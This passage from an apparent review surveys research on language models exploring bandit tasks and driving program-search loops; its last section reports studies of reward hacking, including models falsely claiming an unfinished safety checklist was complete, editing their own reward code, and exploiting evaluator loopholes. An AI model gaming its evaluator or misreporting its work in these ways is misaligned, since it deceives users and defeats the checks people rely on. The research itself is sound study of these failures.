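Good bandit algorithms give uncertain options some extra credit. The upper confidence bound algorithm, or UCB, picks the option with the highest value of

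average payoff + α √(ln t / n)

where t is the number of rounds so far, n is how often the player has tried the option, and α sets the size of the bonus. With α = 1, an option that has averaged 0.6 over 20 tries gets 0.99, while one that has averaged 0.5 over two tries gets 1.74, so UCB picks the second. Thompson sampling, a form of the posterior sampling described earlier, instead explores by acting on a randomly drawn guess about the payoffs.

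### The 2024 experiments

*Can Large Language Models Explore In-Context?* (Krishnamurthy, Harris and colleagues, 2024) tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2 on a bandit problem with five options. One option gave a reward 60% of the time and each of the others 40%. Most runs lasted 100 rounds, and each prompt stated the length of the run and the results so far. The 32 prompt designs combined five two-way choices, such as whether to include a hint about balancing exploration and exploitation, whether to list past rounds or give each option's average, and whether to let the model reason before answering.

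The main failure was that a model stopped trying the best option early on and never came back to it. The table shows how often this happened in the second half of a 100-round run:

| Player | Runs | Never chose the best option in the second half |
|---|---|---|
| UCB | 1,000 | 2% |
| Thompson sampling | 1,000 | 1% |
| Greedy algorithm | 1,000 | 48% |
| GPT-4, basic prompt | 10 | 50% |
| GPT-4, hint only | 10 | 70% |
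| GPT-4, averages only | 10 | 60% |
| GPT-4, reasoning only | 10 | 50% |
| GPT-4, hint, averages and reinforced reasoning | 10 | 0% |

Of all the combinations tested, only the last succeeded. ("Reinforced" means that the prompt reminded GPT-4 a second time to reason.) With some other prompts, the model avoided this failure by choosing all the options about equally often, so it never used what it had learned.

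The successful prompt worked at temperature 0, which makes the model's answers deterministic, so the model's exploration didn't come from random sampling. But with only ten runs per prompt, the importance of the averages is less certain than the paper suggests. In 40 longer runs, the failure rate was 3% with averages and 12% with the full list of rounds. Chance could easily produce that difference, which is about one failed run compared with five.

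Judging exploration by reward would also have been misleading. After 100 rounds, the basic prompt had a higher median reward than the successful prompt, because the runs that happened to settle on the best option early did very well. Over 500 rounds, more than 60% of runs with the basic prompt failed, and its average reward fell well below that of the bandit algorithms.

*EVOLvE* (Nie, Su and colleagues, 2024) tested two Gemma models and Gemini 1.5 Flash and Pro on 16 bandits, with 30 runs of each. Runs lasted 200 or 1,000 rounds, depending on the number of options. It compared every pair of methods on each bandit and credited a method with a win if it earned significantly more than the other. Gemini 1.5 Pro won 45.5% of its comparisons when it saw the full history and 60.0% when it saw averages, while UCB won 90.6%.

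They also had ordinary code calculate UCB's average and bonus for every option and put both in the prompt. The model only had to add the two numbers for each option and choose the largest sum, but Pro's win rate was still only 59.6%. On bandits with rewards of 0 or 1, Flash with this help chose the best option 14.4% of the time over the first 100 rounds and 16.8% over 1,000, while UCB went from 32.7% to 65.0%. Fine-tuning Flash on UCB's choices worked better, raising its win rate from 27.7% to 65.6%. These models could learn to imitate exploration from examples more easily than they could explore by following a prompt.

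The most positive early result came from a different task. In *LLMs Are In-Context Bandit Reinforcement Learners*, Monea, Bosselut and colleagues (2024) asked models to sort up to 10,000 queries into categories, such as 77 kinds of banking question. After each answer, they told the model only whether it was right. With fixed weights, Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy on the banking questions rose from 6.2% to 72.2%.

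When the prompt simply accumulated every attempt, the models didn't learn effectively. They did once the loop dropped all the wrong answers and added randomness, either by raising the sampling temperature to 2 or by showing a random 10% of past successes in each prompt. Removing or reversing the rewards eliminated nearly all the improvement, unlike in the experiments by Kwon and colleagues. But in the versions that worked best, every attempt in the prompt was a success, so the reward acted mainly through the loop's filter. Randomness produced new guesses, the filter kept the correct ones, and the model generalized from them. Monea and colleagues describe the process similarly, as exploration and filtering combined with ordinary in-context learning.

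### Reasoning models

GPT-4 may have failed partly because it had trouble comparing averages, a simpler problem than an inability to explore. In *Should You Use Your Large Language Model to Explore or Exploit?*, Harris and Slivkins (2025) removed exploration from the task by giving models a finished history of results for five options and asking which had the highest average. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 often got this wrong, especially when the history was long or the averages were close, while GPT-5 mini was always right. A model that can't tell which option has done best so far can't sensibly decide when to try another, so Harris and Slivkins consider this a partial explanation for the 2024 results.

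Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing Exploration-Exploitation Strategies of LLMs and Humans*, measured exploration more directly. They fitted each player's choices to the rule

P(choose k) ∝ exp(β[Q_k + φS_k + ρR_k])

Q_k is the estimated payoff of option k and S_k is the uncertainty about it. R_k is 1 if the player chose k in the previous round and 0 otherwise. A low β means more random choices, while a positive φ means that the player favors uncertain options, which it could learn more about. The distinction matters because a model can also choose unfamiliar options at random.

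In a task with two options and ten rounds, reasoning raised φ and usually made choices less random. OpenAI's o3-mini, set to high reasoning, had a higher φ than the 45 people in an earlier study. In a task with four options whose payoffs drifted over 300 rounds, reasoning still raised φ in o3-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, but both remained well below human levels. Reasoning therefore seems to help models explore deliberately, but less when they have to keep rechecking options they have already tried.

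The tasks in *Failing to Explore* (JafariRaviz, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) resemble program search more closely than either bandit does. Models were prompted to find the highest reward they could within a stated number of queries, and only the best result counted. In TreeSearch, the model explores a tree by querying the rewards of points next to those it has already visited. Some branches start with high rewards and then level off, while others start low and climb to the highest rewards in the tree. A model that always follows the best early results will therefore end up on a branch that levels off.

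The table shows rewards as a share of the maximum on one instance of each task. In HillSearch, the model looks for the peak of a hidden curve, and in MaxSatSearch it sets true-or-false variables to satisfy hidden conditions.

| Task and number of queries | GPT-5 | GPT-5 mini | GPT-5 mini with reasoning | Simple rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HillSearch, 36 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.61 | 0.94 |
| TreeSearch, 36 | 0.58 | 0.67 | 0.53 | 0.94 |
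| TreeSearch, 60 | 0.77 | 0.73 | 0.68 | 0.97 |
| MaxSatSearch, 36 | 0.68 | 0.61 | 0.59 | 0.77 |
| MaxSatSearch, 48 | 0.78 | 0.67 | 0.66 | 0.84 |

Simple rules a few lines long beat every model on all three tasks. Tests on 50 instances of each task showed the same overall trends. The rule for TreeSearch picks the next point at random, favoring points whose parents had high rewards. It has the same form as FunSearch's rule for selecting programs. Reasoning made GPT-5 mini worse in every row, although it helped Qwen3-8B on TreeSearch. GPT-5 dates from August 2025, so newer models may do better.

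JafariRaviz and colleagues also split the same number of queries among several independent attempts and kept the best result. They prove that splitting can't beat the best possible single attempt on these tasks, yet it consistently improved the models' results. The models must therefore have been using a single long attempt poorly, probably because they committed to a mediocre solution too early.

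### Exploration supplied by the loop

Designers of program search don't need the model to explore well if the loop can make the search explore. The simplest way is to raise the sampling temperature, which makes unlikely words more likely, so the same prompt produces more varied programs. For comparison, *DORA Explorer* (2026) includes a version that lowers the temperature exponentially during the run, so a fixed schedule determines when the search shifts from exploration to exploitation.

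FunSearch's islands protect variety in another way, since a kind of program that takes an early lead on one island can't immediately crowd out the programs on the others. Splitting queries among independent attempts has a similar effect, which may explain why it helped in *Failing to Explore*. Song and colleagues used alternating instructions to put the choice of whether to explore in the prompt, but in their main version ordinary code determined when the model should try something different.

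The most elaborate example is BOPRO, which adds Bayesian optimization to OPRO. Agarwal, Arivazhagan and colleagues (2025), in *Searching for Optimal Solutions with LLMs via Bayesian Optimization*, describe each step roughly as follows:

1. An embedding model converts every earlier solution into a list of numbers, which serves as its position on a map. Similar solutions should be close together.
2. A statistical model called a Gaussian process uses the scores to predict how good each position is and how uncertain that prediction is.
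3. A formula picks a promising position. One version adds a bonus for uncertainty, as UCB does, and another uses Thompson sampling.
4. The loop fills the prompt with the earlier solutions closest to that position.
5. The language model writes new solutions, the evaluator scores them, and the loop updates its predictions.

Their example is a search for the hidden word "wordsmith". OPRO would show the model the highest-scoring guesses, "word" and "sentence". BOPRO might instead show it "lock" and "metal", which score lower but could lead to "locksmith" and then to "wordsmith". The loop uses worse guesses now to get a better result later, as an optimizer of the whole run should, but the model doesn't choose them.

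The model can't make that choice because BOPRO's prompts leave out the scores and order the solutions by closeness to the chosen position. Agarwal and colleagues report that removing scores from the prompts modestly improved results across the methods they tested, including their version of OPRO. Yang and colleagues found instead that showing accuracies in the prompt helped. The conflict suggests that the benefit of showing scores depends on the task or the model.

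With Mistral Large as the proposer and 1,000 guesses, BOPRO found the hidden word at least 10 percentage points more often than OPRO, which improved quickly and then stalled. In designing drug molecules, BOPRO did slightly better on average and proposed 17% fewer invalid molecules.

On program search, however, BOPRO did worse than OPRO, and worse even than repeatedly sampling from one unchanging prompt. The task used 130 hard puzzles in which a program had to transform one row of colored cells into another. The researchers attribute the result to the map, where two programs that differ by a single "less than" sign have almost the same position but can have very different scores. The scores of nearby programs are therefore little help in choosing what to try next.

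Exploration still seemed useful. On the puzzles where the starting programs scored lowest, OPRO's performance dropped sharply, while repeated sampling and the Thompson sampling version of BOPRO did best. Building on the best program so far works well only when that program is close to a solution.

A similar division of labor worked in other studies. Harris and Slivkins had a language model suggest a small set of candidates, such as possible titles for a paper, for a standard bandit algorithm to choose from. The model's suggestions were much better than those of simpler methods. *Toward Efficient Exploration by Large Language Model Agents* (2025) built a GPT-4o agent around ordinary posterior sampling. On a combination lock and the word game Wordle, the best agents without that structure didn't significantly outperform this agent, even when they used the stronger reasoning model DeepSeek-R1.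 With only 20 trials on the lock and 40 on Wordle, the tests could have missed a moderate difference.

### Does poor exploration mean there is no goal?

A proposer could pursue the final score but plan badly, just as a chess beginner can try to win and still lose quickly. The results give this some support. GPT-4 explored well when it was given average rewards, a hint and room to reason, and reasoning made newer models favor uncertain options. Help with arithmetic and planning probably wouldn't make such a difference if the models had no tendency to pursue reward.

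But models sometimes explore poorly even when they have the information they need. Gemini 1.5 Pro had UCB's numbers in its prompt and still fell far short of UCB. *LLMs are Greedy Agents* (2025) reports that Gemma 2 27B reasoned correctly about how to solve a bandit 87% of the time, yet in 58% of those cases it chose greedily, taking the best option it had already tried. This looks more like a failure to act on a plan than an error in planning. Reinforcement learning on the task's rewards made the smaller Gemma 2 2B less greedy, so a model's tendency to explore may come partly from training.

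Successful exploration is ambiguous too, because the one prompt that worked for GPT-4 suggested exploring. A model that follows this suggestion may be obeying an instruction rather than exploring to raise its score. Varying how many rounds remain, as suggested earlier, can distinguish these explanations. New information is worthless in the last round, so a model pursuing the highest total would choose option A, while an obedient model might still try B. An experimenter should hold the history fixed and change only the stated number of rounds, because a run that is actually longer also gives the model more chances to get lucky.

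This test works on a frozen model that starts afresh with each call, because a prompt can describe the whole run. Krishnamurthy and colleagues did this by stating the horizon and the history in every prompt. Program-search prompts usually don't describe the run. FunSearch's prompt doesn't mention that a million calls may follow, so even a model that cares about the final score could reasonably respond by writing the best program it can.

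The loop may also make it pointless to accept a low score now in order to learn something. In FunSearch, with the selection temperature at 1, a group of programs five points behind another is about 1/148 as likely to supply a parent. OPRO keeps only the 20 best instructions. A deliberately risky program or instruction that scores badly will therefore rarely appear in a later prompt, so the proposer usually can't learn from it. A fair test of whether the proposer plans across calls would also have to guarantee that later prompts include the result of its experiment, however bad the score.

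## How much of a search's progress comes from the loop?

A loop that drops most low-scoring candidates makes it hard for a proposer to learn from risky experiments. It also lets the score rise even if the proposer isn't aiming to raise it.

### Improvement without a goal

Suppose a bin-packing function fills 81% of the space. The proposer receives this function and a request to write a variation of it, without any scores or explanation of what the function is for. One variation in ten fills 1 percentage point more than its parent, and the other nine fill 1 point less. If every variation became the next parent, the score would fall by an average of 0.8 points per call.

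Now let the loop request ten variations per round, evaluate them, and make the best one the next parent. If all ten are worse, it keeps the old parent. With p as the chance that a variation is an improvement and N as the number of variations, the expected gain per round is

1 − (1 − p)^N = 1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.65 points

After 20 rounds, the function fills about 94% of the space. The proposer is no better on the last call than on the first, and its only information about the score comes from the choice of parent.

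Most of this gain comes from building on the winners. The 20 rounds use 200 calls. If the loop instead spent all 200 on variations of the original function and kept the best, it would almost certainly end at 82%, because no single variation gains more than a point.

A proposer that uses scores could still speed this up. If printed scores raised p from 10% to 12%, the gain per round would rise from 0.65 to 0.72 points, or by 11%. Later in a search, when improvements are rarer, raising p from 1% to 1.2% would increase the gain from 0.096 to 0.114 points, or by 19%. Both examples raise p by 20%, so ten tries per round reduce the advantage of a better proposer much more when improvements are easy to find than when they are rare.

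The example also shows why no single percentage of a search's progress can be attributed to the loop. The score falls without selection, and it stays at 81% if the proposer never finds an improvement. Progress requires both selection and a proposer that can find improvements, so an experiment can only measure how much worse a search gets when researchers change one of them.

FunSearch is fairly close to the example because its prompts contain no scores, though they list the better parent last. It still found the 512-point set.

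### Turning inheritance off

In *Lineage Is Memory*, Yang and Shi (2026) measured how much a search gains from building on its winners. They ran 1,750 searches across nine tasks. In seven tasks the candidate was a prompt for another language model, and in two it was a short Python function. In most of the tasks, a good candidate needed hidden information. For example, one starting prompt was "Route the support ticket to a queue", and the names of the six queues appeared only in the feedback on wrong answers.

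In some searches, the proposer edited the best candidate so far. In others, it edited the starting candidate every time, as with the 200 variations of the original function above. Both kinds of search returned their best candidate, which the researchers then tested on new examples. The proposer made up to seven proposals in each search for a prompt and up to eleven in each search for a function.

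Yang and Shi combined these two arrangements with different kinds of feedback. The table gives the average accuracy over seven tasks, with ten runs per task and GPT-4.1 mini as the proposer.

| Feedback in the prompt | Edits the starting candidate | Edits the best so far |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.515 | – |
| First four failures | 0.633 | 0.946 |
| Four varied failures | 0.694 | 0.940 |
| Four random examples, passed or failed | 0.686 | 0.886 |
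| Summary of all failures | 0.671 | 0.864 |
| Summary of all failures, with correct answers | 0.789 | 0.928 |

Inheritance, in which the proposer edits the best candidate so far, raised accuracy by 0.238 on average across the four kinds of feedback in the original experiment (all but the last row). With Claude Haiku 5.5 on five of the tasks, the gain was 0.222. The best search without inheritance was given a summary of every failure and the correct answers, but it still did worse than a search with inheritance that was given four failures at a time.

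The advantage of inheritance grew over the run. On the five tasks with room to improve, the two kinds of search were close after one proposal, when both had edited the starting candidate and seen the same four failures. They got 0.446 and 0.487 of the search's own examples right. After four proposals, the search without inheritance got 0.564 right and the search with inheritance got 0.946.

The gain depends heavily on the task. It was 0.492 for customer-service replies that had to follow hidden company policies, but about zero for rewriting dates, which the model could already do. Allowing for the small number of tasks widens the 95% interval to between 0.104 and 0.363. On two tasks from public benchmarks, the average gain was 0.088, nearly all of it from the task that hid the category names.

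### Inheritance is also information

Selection should get credit for only part of the 0.238, because a better parent in these experiments also gave the proposer more information. In the bin-packing example, selection works on a proposer that learns nothing.

The parent's text carries part of the information. Once a prompt contains the names of two queues, the next proposal can keep them and add a third. Across the tasks, new candidates still solved 70% to 95% of the examples that their parents had solved. The parent's remaining errors are also informative, because the examples it solves drop off the list of failures and others take their place. On the five tasks with room to improve, the failures shown to the proposer over a run covered 46% to 86% of the examples in searches with inheritance. Without inheritance, the proposer was shown the same four failures every round, which made up 17%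 to 25% of the examples.

An experiment with banking questions shows the role of the text especially clearly. The candidate prompt had to sort questions into 12 categories whose names appeared only in the feedback. The basic search with inheritance reached an accuracy of 0.372. When Yang and Shi added a sentence telling the proposer to copy every fact revealed by the feedback into the prompt, accuracy rose to 0.856 and the final prompts named an average of 11.7 categories. With the same sentence but no inheritance, accuracy was 0.317 and every final prompt named exactly four categories, the ones in the feedback the proposer saw each round.

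A frozen proposer has no memory between calls, so here the parent carried information from one call to the next. The model wrote that information, although the loop decided which parent to keep. This fits with Kwon and colleagues' finding that earlier attempts can help a model even when they are shown with the wrong rewards.

The summary with correct answers partly tested this explanation, because it gave a proposer without inheritance information about every kind of failure at once. Inheritance still added 0.139 when both searches had this summary, which suggests that accumulating small edits helps by itself. But the summary reduced all the failures to three to seven patterns, so it may have left out details. Yang and Shi acknowledge that separating the two effects would require showing every failure in full while returning to the starting candidate each time.

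The experiment lacks two conditions that would be especially useful here. One is inheritance without feedback, the empty cell in the table, which would show what selection achieves when the proposer sees only the parent. The other is feedback that contains only the score. The paper's introduction lists this as an option, but every condition with feedback also included results for individual examples and either failures or a summary of them, so the experiment doesn't show whether a score alone would have helped.

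Without feedback, selection could only keep improvements that the model happened to write. The starting function read 21% of file sizes correctly, and the best of up to eleven rewrites read 74%, because the model had already learned many ways to write a file size. On the queue task, accuracy stayed at 0 because no rewrite contained the right names.

Feedback sometimes made results worse. On a function that converts durations such as "1h 30m" into seconds, searches without inheritance did better with no feedback (0.633) than with four failures as feedback (0.562). The proposer fixed the formats in those failures instead of writing the more general function it would otherwise have tried.

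A larger proposer made no clear difference. Replacing GPT-4.1 mini with GPT-4.1 on three tasks changed accuracy by between −0.069 and +0.002, while inheritance added 0.380 with the larger model. This is weak evidence that the choice of model is unimportant in general, because the two models belong to the same family. The main difficulty in these tasks was also recording facts that the feedback had already revealed, which a stronger model has little advantage in doing.

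### Search against repeated sampling

A common way to measure the value of a loop is to compare it with asking the model for many programs independently and keeping the best. In *Random Baselines for Simple Code Problems are Competitive with Code Evolution*, Gideoni, Tang and colleagues tested this baseline on nine problems from the AlphaEvolve paper. It matched AlphaEvolve on two of them, and it matched or beat ShinkaEvolve, an open-source program search, on eight.

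Gideoni and colleagues suggest that some of the reported progress comes from people formulating problems in ways that make them easy to optimize. In bin packing, for example, people, rather than the loop or the proposer, came up with the idea of giving every bin a priority. AlphaEvolve did better in the other seven comparisons, so its loop may help, but a stronger model or a larger budget could also explain those results.

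Novikov and colleagues removed parts of AlphaEvolve's loop and tested each version on two problems, finding faster ways to multiply matrices and arranging as many equal spheres as possible around a central one. One version gave the language model the same initial program every time, so later programs could not build on earlier ones. Others removed the background information from the prompt, the evolving instructions, the ability to change the whole file, or the larger language model. Every version did worse than the full system.

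Inheritance helps on difficult mathematical problems as well as on tasks with hidden names, and here the stronger model helped too. But none of these versions hid only the scores. The version without inheritance also lost the ideas in later programs, so it leaves the same ambiguity as *Lineage Is Memory*.

*Evolving Inspectable O-RAN Slicing xApps with LLMs* (Dehghan Tarzjani and Krishnamachari, 2026) compares methods of searching for programs that divide a mobile network's capacity among several services as the signal strength changes. Each search used 64 proposals from Claude Haiku 4.5. The researchers ran each method ten times and tested the final programs on 200 simulated signal patterns that the search hadn't used.

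| Method | Average score | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 64 independent programs, keep the best | 0.158 | 0.160 |
| Evolution from scratch | 0.327 | 0.192 |
| Evolution from a simple starting program | 0.529 | 0.219 |
| Evolution from an expert's program | 0.677 | 0.045 |
| The expert's program, unchanged | 0.613 | – |

Evolution from scratch scored about twice as high as independent sampling. With ten runs each and this much variation, the difference is only a little more than two standard errors, so its size is quite uncertain. The independent calls also lacked both the parent's code and the feedback included in the evolutionary prompts, which gave the parent's score and details such as how often each service missed its target.

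The simple starting program scored −0.016 on the test patterns, far below the 0.158 from independent sampling, yet starting evolution from it raised the result from 0.327 to 0.529. The program contained a formula, missing from the task description, for how much data each unit of capacity can carry at a given signal strength. A low-scoring parent can therefore contain useful information, even though a loop that selects by score would normally discard it.

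In *Where Should the Evaluation Budget Go in LLM-Driven Agent Scaffold Evolution?*, Luo, Huang and colleagues (2026) removed evaluation during a search for programs that coordinate calls to a language model and tools. The candidates stayed relatively poor and improved little over 80 proposals. As in the other comparisons, removing evaluation affected both the selection of parents and the information available to the proposer.

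Scores didn't have to be accurate to keep the search going. When Luo and colleagues scored each candidate on only a random part of the 300 tasks set aside for the search, they got candidates close in quality to those from a search with full evaluation. Such scores can be rough. In replays of past searches, the loop scored each candidate on 60 random items out of 300 and used a statistical model to estimate the rest, and it put pairs of similar candidates in the right order only 63% of the time. Selection can still make progress with this many wrong decisions, as long as it is right more often than wrong.

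### Different models in the same loop

If the loop produced nearly all of a search's progress, changing the model would make little difference. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested this in *What Makes an LLM a Good Optimizer?* by running 15 language models in the same fixed loop. The eight tasks included finding short routes between cities, writing prompts, fitting equations to data and writing bin-packing functions. On each task, every model started from the same initial candidates and ran for 30 generations. The loop chose parents from the top 20% of candidates and gave them to the model with their scores and an instruction to produce something better.

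On a scale where scores are comparable across tasks, the models' final averages ranged from 59.3 for GPT-3.5 Turbo to 81.6 for a Mistral model with 24 billion parameters. The Mistral model finished ahead of GPT-4o (77.4), although GPT-4o did better on the tasks without a loop (53.3 against 42.8). DeepSeek-V3 had the best average after one generation but not after 30.

Zhang and colleagues looked for what distinguished the better searches. They measured each model's zero-shot ability as its best result from 12 attempts without a search. They also measured the breakthrough rate, which is how often a generation beat the best score so far. The breakthrough rate explained about twice as much of the variation in final results as zero-shot ability did. How different the new candidates were from earlier ones explained almost none of that variation. The good searches made frequent small improvements,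 usually by staying near candidates that already scored well.

This result is partly built into the measure, because a search that beats its own record more often will usually end with a higher record. The more useful measure is how often a new candidate beats the parents in its prompt, which is close to p in the bin-packing example. Adding this rate to a statistical model that already included zero-shot ability and the size of each edit raised the explained variation from 20% to 37%. But the rate comes from the same runs whose results it was used to explain, so it isn't a prediction.

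On three tasks, they also took a model that often improved on the parent solutions and replaced some of its calls with calls to a model that rarely did, though the two had similar zero-shot ability. As the share of replaced calls grew, final scores fell steadily on the route and bin-packing tasks, while the effect on the prompt-writing task was weaker and less consistent. The models may also differ in other ways, such as how they reason, but the results show that the loop can't fully make up for a weaker proposer.

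Models can also differ a lot in reliability. In an earlier stage of the radio-network study by Dehghan Tarzjani and Krishnamachari, 65% of the programs from Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite failed to load or run, compared with 5% of those from Claude. The loop can discard broken programs, but generating them still uses up calls.

These results don't establish that the better proposers were pursuing the score. Every model received scores, but a model that ignored them could still often improve on the parent solutions because it had more knowledge of packing or routes. Separating these explanations would require running the same models with the scores hidden. Most of the 15 models also date from 2024 or earlier, and current models may differ from one another in other ways.

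### What searches do with their history

A search with 100 iterations builds a long record of what worked and what didn't. If the proposer or the loop used this record well, the search should rarely repeat itself.

*What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?* gives reason to doubt that this happens. In the median run of its 121-run dataset, EvoTrace, about 30% of the lines added were ones that an earlier edit in the same lineage had deleted. This share grew over time in 118 runs. The deleted lines typically came back after five iterations. One search changed a setting from 0.99992 to 0.99988, later changed it back, then deleted it and restored it again.

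The 30% figure probably overstates the problem. The main text describes the restored lines as identical to the deleted ones, but according to the appendix, the figure also includes lines that differ in numbers, comments or spacing. Some generic lines, such as a single closing bracket, may match by coincidence. Restoring a line can also make sense after the surrounding code has changed, and the paper doesn't compare the figure with how often human programmers restore deleted lines.

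Still, one would expect this repetition from a frozen proposer with little history in its prompt. The database contains the old program and its score, but that doesn't help unless the loop puts them in the prompt or checks new proposals against them.

The researchers also replayed 36 prompts that had led to a new best program, sending each one to a language model ten times. Nearly all the new programs ran, but almost none were identical to the original. In the median case, the new programs reached 76% of the original's score. The researchers conclude that resending the prompt broadly reproduces the improvement, though not the particular program.

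The 76% figure doesn't fully support that conclusion, because it is a percentage of the whole score rather than of the improvement over the parent. Suppose a parent scored 84 and the new best program scored 88. A replay that reached 76% of 88 would score 67, well below the parent. If the typical improvement was small, the typical replay made the program worse, and the original success was a lucky sample that the loop kept. Settling this would require comparing the replays' scores with the parents'. At least one prompt, for packing circles, did produce equally good programs again.

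The winning programs also had surprisingly few ancestors. In runs of 100 iterations, the median winner was six edits removed from the starting program on the mathematical tasks and four on the programming contests. Most proposals did not lead to the winning program, as in the bin-packing example, where at most one variation in each round of ten survives.

Ordinary numerical tuning could replace much of the later part of a search. The researchers took programs from the middle of a search, had a language model list the adjustable numbers in each, and used Bayesian optimization to choose better values. With 24 evaluations, this improved 22 of 36 programs. The researchers compared 15 of the tuned programs with the best score from the full search, and 13 matched or beat it. On one geometry problem, tuning a mid-search program raised its score to 0.886, compared with 0.521 for the full search.

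Bayesian optimization uses every score it has seen to choose the next values. Its strong results suggest that the proposers learned much less from the scores, at least when tuning numbers. They also mean that a late rise in the score of a mathematical search may be weak evidence of the language model's ability to find new ideas.

Some of the measured progress wasn't real improvement either. On ten programming-contest problems, the searches optimized a public score, and the researchers later checked the resulting programs on private tests. The private score rose in nine of the 30 combinations of problem and search system, fell in nine and didn't change in twelve. Six of the nine drops were smaller than 70 rating points, but the other three were between 489 and 1,995. On one problem, OpenEvolve gained 1,606 points on the private tests and ShinkaEvolve lost 1,610, although both had improved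 their public scores. The paper's text says that two of the four systems did worse on the private tests in at least 30% of cases, but by its counts three did.

Selection can cause such a gap even if the proposer doesn't contribute to it. Suppose that ten programs all fill 90% of the space on average, but the evaluator's sample of items shifts each measured score by a random amount with a standard deviation of 1 point. The best of the ten will appear to fill about 91.5%. If the loop keeps that program and tests it on new items, its expected score is 90% again.

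## Does a proposer that sees scores exploit flaws in the evaluator?

Selection on noisy scores favors lucky programs. An evaluator can also have a systematic flaw that lets a program score well without doing the job the evaluator is meant to measure. Reward hacking means raising the score through such a flaw.

Such flaws are useful because they separate two goals that usually lead to the same edits. Suppose that when a bin-packing function crashes on an item, the evaluator skips that item instead of rejecting the program. A function that crashes on every hard-to-pack item might then score 99% while leaving half the items unpacked. A proposer whose goal is good packing code should avoid writing such a function, while one whose goal is a higher score should write it if it finds the flaw.

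This works only if the prompt states the purpose separately from the score. OPRO's prompt asks for a text with the highest possible score, so a proposer that exploited a flaw in the evaluator would be following its instructions.

### An exploit can be an accident

Crashing on awkward items is also an ordinary bug. Suppose that a proposer with no interest in the score writes it by accident once in 500 calls. The chance that a run of 1,000 calls contains it at least once is

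1 − (1 − 1/500)^1000 ≈ 0.86

Once the bug appears, the program containing it has the highest score in the database, so the loop keeps selecting that program as a parent and later proposals inherit the bug. Most runs would end with an exploit as the winner even though the proposer never aimed at one. *Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents* (2026) warns that one program with an inflated score can dominate parent selection in this way and make the rest of the search meaningless.

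Finding an exploit in a winning program is therefore weak evidence about the proposer. The evidence would be stronger if the exploit were too elaborate to be an accident, or if exploits became more common among all proposals when the model could see the scores.

### Repeated feedback without a selecting loop

The best-known experiment on the effect of feedback used no program search at all. McKee-Reid, Sträter and colleagues (2024), in *Honesty to Subterfuge*, tested four OpenAI models of the time: GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, o1-preview and o1-mini. They adapted five tasks from earlier work by Denison and colleagues, in all of which a model could earn a high reward only by gaming the task:

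- agreeing with a user's philosophical views
- overrating a user's bad poems
- falsely reporting that a safety checklist was complete (two versions)
- editing the code that calculates the model's own reward

In the checklist tasks, a user running an expensive experiment asks the model whether every item was done before the experiment began. Some items were not done, and the model was responsible for them. The model scores −1 for reporting this honestly and 1 for claiming that the list is complete.

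After each attempt, the researchers showed the model its reward. If the reward was too low, they asked the model to reflect in writing on how to do better, then let it try again with all its earlier attempts and reflections still in the prompt. A run stopped at the first success.

On the harder checklist task, GPT-4o mini never gamed the reward in 10,240 single attempts, while GPT-4o did so in 0.2% of single attempts and o1-mini in 1.1%. With feedback, GPT-4o mini gamed it in 2% of runs, and the rate for the other models rose to as much as 97%. More capable models generally needed fewer rounds of feedback to game the reward. On the last task, feedback didn't lead either model tested, GPT-4o or GPT-4o mini, to edit its reward code.

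Something in the feedback made the model itself more likely to propose the exploit. Having more chances to succeed can't fully explain the result. GPT-4o mini had no successes in 10,240 attempts, so its success rate per attempt is probably at most about 0.03%. Even at that rate, at least one of ten independent attempts would succeed only about 0.3% of the time, well below 2%. Selection can't explain the result either, because the failed attempts stayed in the prompt and no code picked the best ones.

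It's less clear that the reward was responsible. McKee-Reid and colleagues added the reward, the earlier attempts and the request to reflect all at once, and didn't test retries and reflection without the reward. A request to do better already implies that the first answer was wrong. The checklist tasks have only two possible answers, so a model that merely switches after a failure will arrive at the exploit without searching for a flaw. The researchers also note that the models' reasoning often wasn't coherently deceptive, and that some models tried to complete the missing items, although the prompt said it was too late.

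In their most striking transcript, a model reports honestly, then after one reflection plans to deceive the user, and does so. But the researchers had already fine-tuned that model on successful examples of gaming from the first two tasks, so the transcript doesn't show what a prompt alone can do to a model with ordinary training.

### Tweets and essays

Two other 2024 papers, by different groups whose first authors are both named Pan, study in-context reward hacking, in which a model with fixed weights comes to exploit its feedback over repeated rounds.

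*Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement* (Jane Pan, He and colleagues, 2024) describes *Feedback Loops with Language Models Drive In-Context Reward Hacking* (Alexander Pan, Jones and colleagues) as a study of side effects. In that study, a model repeatedly revised tweets to get more engagement from simulated people, and the tweets also became more toxic. This fits a model that pursues engagement, but it doesn't require a flaw in the engagement score, because the tweets may really have become more engaging and the score didn't measure toxicity.

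Jane Pan's group compared a model's scores with the human ratings they were meant to approximate. Over five rounds, one copy of a model revised a college application essay and another copy judged it, giving written feedback and a score from 1 to 10. GPT-3.5 filled both roles in one set of runs, and GPT-4 did in another. Each model completed 92 runs, one for each combination of 23 starting essays and four settings for how much of the earlier exchange each copy saw. Three people then rated each essay using the same instructions as the judge.

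With GPT-3.5, the judge's scores rose well above the human ratings and stayed high, while the human ratings fell in the last round. The gap was smaller with GPT-4. Each revision replaced the last regardless of quality, so the rise in the judge's scores didn't come from selection.

The gap between the judge's scores and the human ones may not have come from the writer either. The researchers also had a fresh copy of the judge rate each essay without the earlier exchange, and its scores stayed close to the human ones. If the writer had found wording that GPT-3.5 overrates, the fresh copy should have overrated it too. The gap was also clear only when the writer and judge had seen the same number of earlier rounds. Jane Pan and colleagues suggest that the two copies share the same flaws and drift toward essays that both misjudge. The fresh copy's scores fit better with a simpler explanation,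 that the judge scored more leniently as the exchange went on.

That distinction matters for program search, where the evaluator is usually a fixed program that doesn't remember earlier candidates. Such a program can have flaws, but it can't become more lenient during a run. Also, the writer in the essay experiment saw its scores in every setting, so the results don't show whether hiding them would have changed the essays.

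### Documented exploits in program search

*Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, which tested AlphaEvolve on 67 problems, describes a "cheating phenomenon" in which the system found loopholes in the setup instead of genuine solutions. Some loopholes arose because the evaluator checked a condition only approximately. For example, if a problem requires a function to be positive everywhere but the evaluator checks only a finite number of points, a function that dips below zero between those points passes.

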